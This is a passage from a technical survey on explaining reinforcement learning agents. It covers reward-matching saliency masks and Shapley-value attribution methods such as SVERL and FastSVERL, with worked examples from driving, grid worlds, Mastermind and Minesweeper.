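The rewards r₁ to r_K come from a run in which the agent always has the full view. The rewards r̃₁ to r̃_K come from a second run that starts in the same state but gives the agent the masked view on the first step. With K = 1, this is the original method. If K covers the rest of the episode, the comparison is between returns.

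The longer window matters when an action has delayed effects. In the oncoming car example from the first section, swerving earned −1, 2 and 2, while keeping straight earned 2, 2 and then either 2 or −10. One-step matching would keep the car in view, but only because swerving earns 3 points less on the first step. If both actions earned 2 on that step, the mask could hide the car, whereas a three-step window would include the collision.

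In Pong, one side scores a point about every 73 steps, so a 10-step window contains a point only about 14% of the time. A 73-step window would usually contain one, though with γ = 0.99 a point at its far end counts for only about half. The number of simulator steps grows in proportion to K. Even with the full-view run recorded in advance, each trial with K = 73 requires 73 new steps instead of one. For 50,000 trials, the same as the number of frames SSINet had, that is 3.65 million steps. Ending a shorter window with the critic's forecast would take fewer simulator steps but bring back the critic's errors.

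A more basic limitation, which lengthening the window doesn't remove, is that the mask affects only the first action. From the second step on, the agent sees everything again and can correct its mistake. A Pong agent that loses sight of the ball for one frame moves its paddle slightly wrong and then recovers, so it will usually win or lose the same points. Even with K equal to the whole episode, the method measures how much reward the agent loses when features are hidden for one step, whereas an operator worried about a broken sensor wants to know how much it would lose if they stayed hidden.

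Masking every frame in the window would address the operator's question more closely and require no extra simulator steps. The agent would then see different pictures in the two runs, but this doesn't matter if only the total rewards are compared. Training would be harder because a single score would rate K masks at once, so the mask network would need many more trials to learn which masks lowered the reward. Yang and colleagues' table of masked returns already hides pixels throughout the game, so their evaluation is stricter than their training objective.

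Chance in the environment can also make the method favour a mask that changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent always keeps straight, and the oncoming car turns off half the time. The agent's return is 5.42 if the car turns off and −4.30 if they collide. With a perfect mask the agent still keeps straight, but if the masked and unmasked runs are independent, half the time exactly one of them ends in a collision. The average squared difference between their returns is then ½ × 9.72² = 47.2. A bad mask that makes the agent swerve always gives a return of 2.42, so its average squared difference is only 27.1. Using the same random seed for both runs solves this, because the perfect mask then gets a difference of 0. Yang and colleagues' formula treats the environment as deterministic, so the problem doesn't arise in their derivation.

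The published evidence for the longer window is limited to pictures from Duckietown with K = 10, where the mask highlights the left and right white lines as before, but further ahead of the car. Yang and colleagues write that the longer window suits games with rare rewards, but they report no results for it in such games.

### The simulator and the price of a pixel

RL-in-RL has to try two actions from exactly the same state. Atari emulators and driving simulators make this possible because they can restore an earlier state. A real car can't return to its state before a crash, and a patient can't receive two treatments in the same condition. SSINet can still be used in these cases because it needs only recorded frames.

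The published pseudo-code starts each one-step episode from a fresh initial state but does not specify how to draw it. If an Atari game restarted each time, the mask network would learn only from opening screens. Implementations should therefore save states from all stages of play and restore them at random.

The other choice is α, and the right value depends on the scale and frequency of the rewards. Yang and colleagues varied α from 0 to 0.4 in the Atari game AirRaid. At 0, the mask showed almost everything. As α rose, the background and buildings faded first, while the player and enemy aircraft stayed brightest.

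A setting that works in AirRaid could fail in Pong. Assume that α = 0.1 and that the penalty averages the mask over all pixels. (The formula uses a plain sum, which would give a fully open mask a penalty of 706, while the error in a reward between −1 and 1 can't exceed 4.) If a black frame changed every reward of 1 or −1 in Pong to 0, the average error would be 0.0136. A mask that left at least 14% of the frame visible would have a penalty of 0.014 or more, so it would score worse than a black frame.

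Shi and colleagues trained SSINet with a range of α values and ranked features by how far α could rise before they disappeared from the mask. In Duckietown, nearby lines stayed visible at higher values than distant ones, as did the inner edges of the lines compared with the outer edges. With RL-in-RL, one could also decide how much return the masked agent may lose, say 5%, and use the largest α that stays within that limit. This would make masks from different games easier to compare, since each would show roughly the least an agent needs to see to earn 95% of its usual return.

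### Features that suffice and features the agent used

A small mask that keeps the reward identifies features that are enough for the agent to earn it, but the agent may have used others. If the vehicle with two cameras needs only one, the penalty on visible pixels will make the mask show one camera and hide the other, and which one it shows may depend on the random starting weights. Training several masks with different seeds would reveal this, because some would show the first camera and others the second.

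Measuring comprehensiveness on the return would also reveal a substitute, because the agent would still earn a high return from only the part of the frame that the mask hides. VisionMask's contrast between features is a similar check, applied to actions instead of the return. When Zuo and colleagues tested it on Super Mario Bros, adding it to the contrast between actions changed the scores only slightly, while the limit on the mask's size accounted for most of the change.

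A mask can even omit a feature that the agent depends on every time. Jethani and colleagues call such features "control flow" features, because they determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, doctors should use heart scans to judge the patient's risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector that receives the troponin value as input can use it to choose the right image and reveal only that image, leaving troponin out of the explanation.

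Jethani and colleagues prove this for a selector and predictor trained together, but a mask for a frozen agent could do something similar. Suppose a driving agent brakes at red lights and also brakes when the screen goes black. At a red light, the mask network can hide everything, and the agent still brakes and earns its usual reward. At a green light, the network shows the lane. The traffic light may never appear in any mask, although the agent's driving depends on it. Because the agent is frozen, the mask network can exploit only reactions the agent already has, but the agent's reactions to black frames are arbitrary because it saw none in training.

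Researchers are still working on this problem for ordinary prediction models. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes revealing features one at a time, choosing each based only on those already revealed. Such a selector couldn't react to the traffic light without first revealing it. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and a similar method, INVASE, can still leak information when the answer depends only on a feature's sign.

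The mask network can also make mistakes. On a zigzag road the car had never seen in training, both SSINet and RL-in-RL highlighted the grass beside the road. Shi et al. and Yang et al. conclude that the agent's attention had shifted to the grass. But each mask network had also learned only from familiar roads, so the highlighted grass could be its error rather than the agent's. Painting over the grass in the simulator and letting the car drive would show which one made the error.

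### Trained masks after RL-in-RL

Later work on trained masks has mostly moved away from explaining the reward of a finished agent. VisionMask trains its mask to match the agent's actions, as earlier methods did. In *MaDi* (2023), a small network dims distracting pixels while the agent is still learning, to help the agent perform well rather than to explain it.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a reward-based mask. It also trains the masks along with the agent. Its R-Mask method passes the visible features and the agent's action to a network that predicts the reward, and the masks learn to keep the features needed for that prediction. The learned reward model is differentiable, so the method needs neither resets nor trial and error. But it explains which features predict an action's reward, while RL-in-RL searches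 for the features an agent has to see to choose an action that earns that reward.

R-Mask's agent made the same decision from the masked input as from the full input in 84.6% of cases in the game Gopher and 65.8% in MsPacman. When Lu and colleagues dropped the terms that keep the masks small and separate, the MsPacman figure rose to 88.2%, but the masks left 93% of the input visible instead of 44%.

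They also tried Q-Mask, a version in which the agent learns its Q-values from masked input. Its masks were less distinct and included irrelevant objects. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent may have linked its rewards to changes in the displayed score. In MsPacman, the Q-Mask agent's best score was 19.75, compared with 27.86 for R-Mask. Q-Mask did better in a small grid world where the relevant features were known, and its masks matched those features more closely than R-Mask's did.

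To attribute the return, Beechey and Şimşek use Shapley values instead of a trained mask. These scores add up to the difference between the agent's return when it sees every feature and its return when it sees none, so two interchangeable cameras share the credit that a sparse mask would give to only one.

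## Dividing the return among features with Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly earned sum among the players who earned it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve by acting together. Applying it to an agent means treating the features as the players and the return as the sum to be divided. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is about how the agent would act if it observed only some of its features.

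### The rule and its four axioms

A cooperative game has a characteristic function v, where v(C) is the sum that a group of players C could earn by itself. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a vote in a parliament of 100 members. Three parties, Red, Blue and Green, hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. The vote is worth 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Any two parties together have a majority, but no party has one alone.

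A party's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the outcome when the parties join one at a time in random order. The party that joins second always turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Green has as much power with 2 seats as Blue has with 49. Removing one party at a time would hide this power, because the other two could still pass the vote and every party would score 0.

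The general formula for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)], summed over all groups C without i

where n is the number of players and |C| is the size of the group. The second bracket is what player i adds to the group. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. For Red, the groups "Blue" and "Green" each have a weight of 1/6 and a gain of 1, and the other two groups have a gain of 0, which again gives 1/3.

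Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between what all players earn together and what the game pays with no players.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Linearity: if one adds two games together, each player's scores add up too.
- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any group gets 0.

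Sarpong and Commey outline why only one rule fits. Any characteristic function that gives 0 to the empty group is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 if all members of one particular group take part and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, players outside that group score 0 by nullity, and players inside it share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity then determines the scores in every other game. For example, the vote is the sum of the simple games for the three pairs minus twice the simple game for all three parties, so Red's score is ½ + ½ − 2 × ⅓ = ⅓.

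Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all players satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it would give a quarter of the credit to a fourth party with no seats.

Shapley values also give a consistent answer for the vehicle with two cameras, which earns 9 if it can read the sign and 4 if it has to guess. If one camera is enough, the first to join adds 5 and the second adds nothing. If the vehicle needs both, only the second adds 5. Either way, each camera's score averages 2.5 over the two orders, for a total of 5.

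However, an operator can no longer tell from the equal scores whether losing one camera would leave the vehicle's return unchanged or reduce it by all 5 points. To find which single sensor failure would reduce the return most, the operator still has to remove the sensors one at a time.

### How the agent acts when it lacks a feature

Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). To explain the return, they need, for every subset C of the features, the return v(C) that the agent would earn if it observed only those features. A trained policy takes a complete observation as input, so its weights alone don't determine what it would do with part of one.

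They reject two obvious solutions. One is to train a new agent for each subset, but a new agent solves a different problem and may act nothing like the original, especially if the original played badly. The other is to replace each unknown feature with a placeholder value, but the original agent never learned that this value means "unknown".

Their own solution is to average the agent's behaviour over the situations it might be in, given what it knows:

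π_C(a|s) = Σ p(s′|s_C) × π(a|s′), summed over s′

Here s_C denotes the values of the known features in state s, and p(s′|s_C) is the fraction of the agent's time in states with those values that it spends in s′. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy restricted to the features in C has a smaller average squared difference from the original action probabilities.

To compute the return for a state s and a subset C, one then:

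1. finds all the states the agent visits in which the features in C have the same values as in s
2. averages the agent's action probabilities over these states, weighted by how often it visits each one
3. lets the agent act on these averages whenever it is in s, and normally everywhere else
4. takes the expected return from s as v(C).

Once we have the results for every subset, we use the Shapley formula to compute a score for each feature. The scores add up to the difference between the return when the agent knows all features in s and the return when it knows none of them there. Because the agent acts normally in every other state, any change in the return must come from what it does in s.

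The same framework covers the other two targets. For the action, v(C) is the averaged probability π_C(a|s). For the forecast, v(C) is the critic's forecast averaged over the same states.

### Splitting the road sign into direction and distance

The vehicle that follows road signs is a good test because every step is simple enough to do by hand. Each sign has two features, a direction and a distance. The first sign is (R, 10), meaning right and 10 miles, and the second is (L, 2). The vehicle visits each junction once per trip, so it makes half its decisions at each.

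Either feature identifies the junction. A vehicle that knows only "10 miles" must be at the first junction, where it always turns right. With neither feature, it could be at either junction, so its averaged policy turns each way with probability 0.5. This gives the following values and scores:

| What is explained | Junction | Both known | Only one known | Neither known | Direction's score | Distance's score |
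|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the usual turn | (R, 10) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the usual turn | (L, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return | (R, 10) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | (L, 2) | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Forecast | (R, 10) | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Forecast | (L, 2) | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, direction raises the return from 4 to 9 if the vehicle observes it first, and adds nothing if the vehicle has already observed the distance. Its Shapley value is the average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5. At the first junction, neither feature can add to the return because both turns are equally good. The forecast scores are negative there because either feature shows that the vehicle still has the longer part of the trip ahead.

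### Does the vehicle read the distance?

Suppose the vehicle's program follows the arrow and ignores the distance. The distance still gets 2.5 points of the return at the second junction, because the calculation uses only the states the vehicle visits and the turns it takes there, and in those states "2 miles" always goes with a left turn.

This is conditional averaging, since it averages only over states that agree with the known features. The alternative is marginal averaging, which keeps the known features and fills in the others with values from any visited state, as if the features were independent. It is what the SHAP package uses. For the vehicle that follows the arrow, the two methods give different returns at the second junction:

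| | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Return with both features | 9 | 9 |
| Return with direction only | 9 | 9 |
| Return with distance only | 9 | 4 |
| Return with neither | 4 | 4 |
| Direction's score | 2.5 | 5 |
| Distance's score | 2.5 | 0 |

When only the distance is known, marginal averaging gives the vehicle a left arrow half the time and a right arrow the other half. The vehicle follows whichever arrow it gets, so its return is 4. The distance gets a Shapley value of 0, as expected for a feature the program never reads.

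But marginal averaging also feeds the program signs that don't exist, such as (L, 10). A program that ignores distance isn't affected, but a neural network trained on only the two real signs could do anything at (L, 10). Suppose two networks both take the correct turn at the two real junctions, but on a nonexistent sign one follows the arrow and the other goes by the distance. Marginal averaging gives direction and distance scores of 5 and 0 for the first network and 0 and 5 for the second, even though the two behave identically at the real junctions. Conditional averaging gives 2.5 and 2.5 for both.

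The axioms don't settle the choice. Nullity requires a score of 0 only for a feature that never changes the characteristic function v(C). Under conditional averaging, learning the distance changes v(C), so nullity doesn't require the distance to score 0, even though it is unused.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional averaging, although their framework works with either. They argue that one can't interpret a policy's output in a state that doesn't exist. They also consider unused features rare, because neural networks tend to make some use of every input. The first argument is stronger. In Pong, the enemy paddle follows the ball, so drawing the two independently would constantly separate them and produce frames the agent has never seen. The second gives conditional averaging little support, because a feature that a network barely uses should get a score near 0, but conditional averaging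 can give it half the credit.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the opposite side. In one example, a linear model ignores feature x₁ and multiplies feature x₂ by β. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Conditional averaging gives x₁ a score of ρβx₁/2, so with ρ = 0.9 and β = x₁ = 1, the unused feature gets 0.45. Rozenfeld argues that this happens because conditional averaging treats a correlation between two features as if each caused the other. Rozenfeld accepts that marginal averaging can produce impossible inputs, such as a driving licence held by someone under 16, but regards this as a practical problem that can often be reduced.

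Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when marginal averaging produced the ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model marginal averaging ranks features by exactly how much setting them to their averages changes the output.

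Conditional averaging did better in their other experiment, which took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse model picks a few genes from each correlated group, sometimes the wrong ones. Conditional averaging spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

For an agent, the loan question becomes what this particular network would lose without a reading. The vehicle that follows the arrow would lose nothing if the distance display broke, so marginal averaging gives the right answer and conditional averaging is off by 2.5 points. The gene question becomes which readings carry the information that good decisions depend on. A designer choosing sensors for the next vehicle might ask this, because they would want to know that the distance could replace the direction. Anyone who publishes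 Shapley values for an agent's return should therefore state which averaging they used.

### Explaining moves in Mastermind and Minesweeper

Beechey and colleagues apply conditional averaging to two small puzzle games. Their Mastermind board has 16 features, which hold up to three guesses and the clues for each. The explanations of the action, the return and the forecast differ more from one another at the opening move than after the first guess.

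On an empty board, the agent always guesses AA. The empty bottom row gets large positive scores for this action because the agent can see from it that the game has just started. The same squares get large negative scores for the forecast because an agent at the start of a game can expect more wrong guesses than one that already has clues. Every feature gets 0 for the return. Any first guess is as good as any other, so an agent that mistook the opening for a later stage would do no worse.

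Minesweeper is a harder test. The player opens squares on a 4 × 4 grid that hides two mines, and each safe square shows how many of its neighbours are mined. The game has about 175,000 states. The 16 squares are the features, so there are 65,536 subsets to evaluate, which Beechey and colleagues describe as about the limit for exact calculation. They estimated the returns by playing out many games from each position.

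Beechey and colleagues examine two successive positions. In the first, the agent opens the square (4, 2), and its number then reveals the location of one mine. In both positions, (4, 2) gets the highest score for the action and for the return. They explain that this is because no other square determines that mine's location.

The explanation fits the second position but can't fit the first, where the square is still closed and its number is unknown. The credit in the first position presumably comes from knowing that the square is closed, because an agent without that information would sometimes act as if it had already opened it.

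In the second position, the two closed squares that hide mines get negative scores for the return, so knowing that they are closed lowers the expected return on average. Beechey and colleagues suspected that this knowledge makes the agent more likely to open them, and confirmed this by attributing the probability of opening each square to the features.

In the first position in the 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues, knowing that the square over one of the mines is closed also makes the agent more likely to open it. The square's return score still isn't negative, because the same knowledge increases the probability of the best move, opening (4, 2), by much more. The return scores measure only the net effect, so the follow-up attributions were necessary to separate the two effects.

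### Why some averages are always zero

Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional averaging, every feature's score averages exactly 0 over all the states the agent visits when the scores explain the probability of a given action or the forecast. In these cases, the average can't summarize how much each feature matters across the thousands of states an agent passes through.

The road signs show why. The vehicle turns right at half of its junctions, and it would still turn right half the time overall if it knew only the direction, only the distance, or neither. Learning a feature raises the probability of turning right in some states and lowers it in others, and the changes cancel. Direction's score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Its forecast scores, −0.25 and 0.25, also cancel.

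Scores for the return don't have to cancel across states, because acting on less information can lower the return in one state without raising it in another. With both features, the vehicle earns 8 and 9 at the two junctions, or 8.5 on average. With neither, it earns 8 and 4, or 6 on average. Direction's scores are 0 and 2.5, or 1.25 on average, and distance accounts for the other 1.25 of the difference.

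Beechey and colleagues leave open whether these averages are useful. Because Shapley values are linear, each average is also a Shapley value. It divides among the features the average return the agent loses by acting without information in a single state. This gives a return average a clear meaning, but it has the same limits as the one-state calculation.

People usually summarise action or forecast scores by averaging their absolute values, as Chen and colleagues did when they ranked genes. This prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling to zero, but it hides whether a feature mostly raises or lowers the quantity being explained.

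### A good story for the wrong feature

Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that attribution methods in general support causal conclusions only under assumptions that people rarely state. A plausible mechanism can easily mislead, as a mistake in the 2023 paper shows.

The paper explained an agent in the Taxi game, where trying to pick up the passenger in the wrong place loses 10 extra points. In one position, where the taxi was on its way to the passenger, the paper reported that the taxi's vertical coordinate contributed much more to the return than its horizontal one. The explanation was that an agent that knew only the taxi's column might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong row, and learning the row would prevent this.

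In 2025, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' values, so the horizontal coordinate actually contributes more. They say the original discussion was partly right but considered only some combinations of features. Learning the row helps a taxi that already knows its column, but a Shapley value also averages over the cases where the taxi doesn't know its column. The original explanation was convincing even though it explained the wrong numbers, which is a good reason to test such explanations separately, as the group did in Minesweeper.

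Negative scores invite another mistake. In a small grid from the 2025 paper, the best move is east from square 1 and north from every other square the agent visits. Square 2 is just to the right of square 1. Each move costs 1, even if the agent bumps into a wall, and reaching the goal pays 10. Hiding the coordinates in one square at a time gives these returns and scores:

| Known coordinates | Return from square 1 | Return from square 2 |
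|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 7 |
| Horizontal only | 6 | 7 |
| Vertical only | 4 | 6.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 6.83 |
| Score of the horizontal coordinate | 4 | 0.33 |
| Score of the vertical coordinate | 2 | −0.17 |

In square 2, the vertical coordinate has a negative score. An agent that knows only its row could also be in square 1, so a third of the time it goes east and hits the wall. An agent that knows nothing goes east only a seventh of the time, because north is the right move in most of the squares it visits.

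The agent earns 7 from square 2 whether it observes both coordinates or only the horizontal one, so removing the vertical coordinate would not improve its return, even though that coordinate's score is negative. The negative score comes entirely from the case in which the agent observes only the vertical coordinate, which never arises in normal operation.

### Hiding a feature in one state or in all of them

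SVERL hides features in only one state, so if the agent can repair a mistake on its next move, even a vital feature's return score may be close to 0 in every state. Yang and colleagues' reward-matching masks have the same limitation.

An agent can lose much more return when a feature is missing everywhere. In an invented example, a robot has to walk ten steps from one end of a corridor to the other. It observes only an arrow pointing toward the other end, which is to the left on half of its trips and to the right on the others. The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for arriving, so its return is 10. Without the arrow, it goes left or right with equal probability, and if it tries to go back from its first square, it bumps into the wall.

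If the arrow is missing in one square in the middle, the robot makes one wrong move on average, walks back and loses 2 points. If it is missing in the first square, the robot loses 1 point. But if the arrow is missing everywhere, the robot wanders back and forth, needs 110 steps on average and loses 100 points. The separate losses for the ten squares add up to only 19 points.

The one-state calculation can also overstate a feature's effect on the return. In square 1 of the small grid, an agent without coordinates goes north six times out of seven, hits the wall and stays where it is. Under the definition, the agent lacks the coordinates every time it is in that square, so it wastes six moves on average and its return drops from 6 to 0. If it lacked them for only one step, its return would drop by 0.86. In a large environment, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, in which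 case both versions give the same result.

The 2023 paper also includes a version that hides features in every state, so the agent always acts on π_C. This version computes the Shapley values of the agent's return from each state and averages them over the states the agent normally visits. Beechey and colleagues give the example of road markings, which may add little to a car's return at any one moment but help throughout the trip. Seeing a pedestrian matters a great deal, but only in a few states. For a grid with the same pattern of best moves as the one above, they report overall scores of 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one.

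This version is much closer to a broken sensor, but the averaged policy becomes less reliable when the agent uses it everywhere. An agent that lacks features makes mistakes and reaches places the original never went. If the values it can still observe there never occurred together on the original's trips, there are no visited states to average over, and the analyst has to invent a rule. The agent also can't use its memory to make up for the missing features, as a real agent with a broken sensor might.

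The later work keeps only the one-state version. Beechey and colleagues chose it in 2025 because it isolates the contribution of the features in a particular state, and Beechey and Şimşek use the same definition in their faster approximation. However, hiding features everywhere takes fewer calculations when scoring many states, because each subset of features needs only one altered policy for the whole environment instead of one for each state. For Minesweeper, that is 65,536 policies in total rather than 65,536 for every position to be explained.

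## Computing Shapley values for large problems

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Minesweeper's 16 squares give 65,536 subsets, while 36 features give 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Each subset requires a separate average of the agent's action probabilities over the matching states, so with Minesweeper's 175,000 states, explaining a single position can mean summing up to 11.5 billion terms.

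Attributing the return takes more computation, because every subset also needs a policy evaluation, an estimate of what the agent earns when it acts on the averaged probabilities. At 100 games per subset, explaining one Minesweeper position would take 6.6 million games, and one state with 36 features would take 6.9 trillion. Rachum and colleagues put the limit of exact calculation at about 20 features.

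### Sampling a few orders

A Shapley value is an average over orders, so one can estimate it from a random sample of them. Beechey and colleagues outline how to do this for the return of feature i in state s:

1. Put the features in a random order and treat those that come before i as known.
2. Draw a state that the agent visits and that matches the known features.
3. Let the agent act in s as it would in the drawn state, then normally, and add up the rewards. If it comes back to s, draw again.
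4. Do the same with i also known, and take the difference between the two returns.

At the vehicle's second junction, for example, direction has a score of 2.5. If distance comes first in the order, learning the direction adds nothing. If direction comes first, the vehicle starts with no information and takes the turn from a randomly drawn junction, which earns it 9 or −1. Once it knows the direction, it earns 9. Each sample is therefore 0 or 10, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,900 samples.

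The number of samples needed depends on how much the samples vary and not directly on the number of features, so sampling remains possible with 36 features. But every state needs its own samples, and needs new ones whenever the agent's policy changes. Sampling is therefore suited to explaining a few moments, such as the seconds before a crash.

### The three networks of FastSVERL

Beechey and Şimşek presented FastSVERL, a method for explaining many states, at NeurIPS 2025. It trains neural networks that can then output the scores for any state in one pass. Explaining the return takes three networks, each relying on the one before.

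The behaviour network predicts the agent's action probabilities from partial input. It receives a state in which a placeholder value replaces every feature outside the subset C, and it learns by minimising

average of [π(a|s) − π̂(a|s, C)]²

over visited states, actions and random subsets. Here π is the agent's policy and π̂ is the network's prediction. Unlike the original agent, this network sees placeholders throughout its training.

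The network can't always predict the agent's exact probability, because states with the same values for the features in C may lead to different actions. For example, when both features of the road sign are hidden, the probability of a right turn is 1 at one junction and 0 at the other. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.5, which is the average that the Shapley calculation needs. The loss stays at 0.25 even though the network has learned the correct average.

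The value network estimates the return. Estimating it separately for every explained state e and every subset C would mean solving 2ⁿ × |S| learning problems, where |S| is the number of states, so a single network takes e and C as additional inputs. Its loss is the critic's usual one:

[r + γV′(s′|e, C) − V(s|e, C)]²

V′ is a copy of the network that changes only periodically, to keep the target steady. After training, the network's output for s = e is v(C), the return from e when the agent observes only the features in C in that state.

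Beechey and Şimşek describe two ways to get the training data. One, on-policy training, collects new experience. Before each step, it draws a state e and a set of features C at random. The agent then uses the behaviour network's probabilities if it is in e and its normal policy otherwise. In a large environment the agent will almost never be in e, so the data will rarely include the only steps where hiding features matters.

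Off-policy training reuses the agent's old experience. It learns Q(s,a|e, C) and then averages the values of the actions in e, weighted by the behaviour network's probabilities. Hiding features affects the result through this average, so the agent never has to act on partial input. But the old experience must cover the actions that an agent with less information would take, and their consequences.

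In some environments one can skip the value network. If the agent can't return to e within an episode, hiding features there affects only one action, and v(C) is simply

v(C) = Σₐ π̂(a|e, C) × Q(e,a)

where Q is the agent's ordinary value function. With both features hidden at the second junction, this gives 4, as before. Mastermind also works this way, because every guess fills another row of the board.

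The Shapley network outputs one score φ̂ᵢ(s) per feature. It learns to make the scores of the features in C add up to what those features contribute together:

[v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(s)]², summed over the features i in C

v(∅) is the value when no features are known. Training draws each subset, apart from the empty and the full one, with probability proportional to

(n − 1) / [(number of subsets of size |C|) × |C| × (n − |C|)]

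With 36 features, about a quarter of the draws leave just one feature visible or just one hidden. If the scores still don't sum to the required total, a final correction divides the difference equally among the features.

The vote in the 100-seat parliament shows why the correction is necessary. A single party contributes 0 and any pair contributes 1. All six subsets have the same weight, and the loss is smallest when each party scores 0.4. These scores add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the correction subtracts 0.2/3 from each and gives the exact Shapley value of 1/3.

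Beechey and Şimşek prove that the behaviour and Shapley networks give exact answers for every visited state if they are flexible enough and training finds the global minimum. They have no such proof for the value network, because there is no known general guarantee that this kind of training converges with deep networks.

### Old data and a changing agent

Sometimes the agent can't collect new experience, and the only states available come from its training, when its policy was different. Beechey and Şimşek use importance sampling to correct for this. They multiply each recorded step's loss by π(a|s)/πₜ(a|s), the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. If the action had probability 0.3 then and has probability 0.9 now, the step's loss is multiplied by three.

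Mastermind-222 is a version of the game with two-letter codes, two possible letters and two guesses. In this game, the weights lowered the behaviour network's error, but new data from the current policy gave better results. In a small grid, the raw weights gave worse results than no weights, and the method worked only after the researchers divided the weights in each batch by their sum.

The weights are meant to make states count more if the current policy visits them more often, but they depend only on the action taken in the state, and for any given state they average to 1. If the old policy went left with probability 0.3 and right with 0.7, and the current one goes left with 0.9 and right with 0.1, the weights are 3 and 1/7, and their average under the old policy is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. With enough data, the weighted loss is therefore the same as the unweighted one, provided the old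 policies sometimes took every action the current one takes. The improvement in Mastermind presumably came from limited data or from actions the old policies never tried.

FastSVERL can also update the explanations while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek tested this with 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates of the explanation networks for each update of the agent. At the two lowest rates, the error in the forecast's Shapley values jumped when the agent's return rose sharply, because the networks still reflected the previous policy. At 10 and 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low. This method could show when during training an agent began to rely on a suspicious cue, although the explanation networks would need many times more updates than the agent.

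### Skipping the behaviour network

Training the behaviour network takes about as long as training the Shapley network. Beechey and Şimşek avoid training it when explaining actions. Each time the Shapley loss needs v(C), they draw one recorded state that matches the features in C and use the agent's action probability there. One draw is a noisy estimate of v(C), the average over matching states, but the noise averages out over many updates and doesn't change which scores minimise the loss.

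In Mastermind-222, this shortcut halved the total training time. The Shapley network finished training before the standard method had finished training its behaviour network, and it was as accurate as a network trained on exact values. The shortcut also works for the forecast. It saves little time for the return, where the value network takes up most of the training time. It works only with on-policy training.

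Drawing the hidden features from recorded states depends on finding other states that match the known features. When most features of a 36-feature board are known, the only match in the data may be the board itself. The draw then returns the agent's original probability, as if the hidden features made no difference.

### Accuracy on small problems

Mastermind-222 has 8 features and 53 states, so Beechey and Şimşek could calculate every Shapley value exactly and compare them with the networks' estimates. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. Errors passed from one network to the next, so the Shapley network was less accurate when it learned from an approximate value network than when it learned from exact values. The value network learned faster from old experience than from new.

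A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. The return in this game is 1, 0 or −2. An error of 0.1 wouldn't hide a feature worth a whole point, but it could reverse the order of two features with scores of 0.2 and 0.3.

The largest game with exact answers was Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states. The networks were accurate there too, but the comparison covered only actions and forecasts because exact return attributions already took too much computation. The return attributions have therefore been checked against exact values, and found accurate, only in Mastermind-222 and in the small grid, which has 2 features and 7 states. Of these two, only the grid tests the hardest part of the value network's task, because an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is and has to act on partial information again, which can't happen in Mastermind.

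Beechey and Şimşek used grids with different numbers of dimensions and side lengths to measure how the amount of computation grows. For a fixed number of features, the number of updates needed to explain actions or forecasts grew roughly as a power of the number of states. Adding features without changing the number of states made little difference. This is much slower growth than doubling with every feature, but in most environments a new feature also multiplies the number of states.

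### Up to 36 features

Beechey and Şimşek then trained FastSVERL on three larger versions of Mastermind, with four-letter codes, three possible letters and four, five or six guesses. They explained actions, forecasts and returns. The table shows the Shapley networks' loss at the end of training, averaged over 10 runs:

| Guesses | Features | States (at least) | Loss for actions | Loss for forecasts | Loss for returns |
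|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 0.0013 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 0.0019 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

In every case the Shapley network's loss levelled off after 0.6 to 0.9 million updates, and the largest game needed only slightly more updates than the smallest. This shows that training is stable and computationally feasible at this size, but not that the scores are right. The networks learn from other networks' estimates, and for the return, Beechey and Şimşek simply stopped training the value network after as many updates as the agent had needed.

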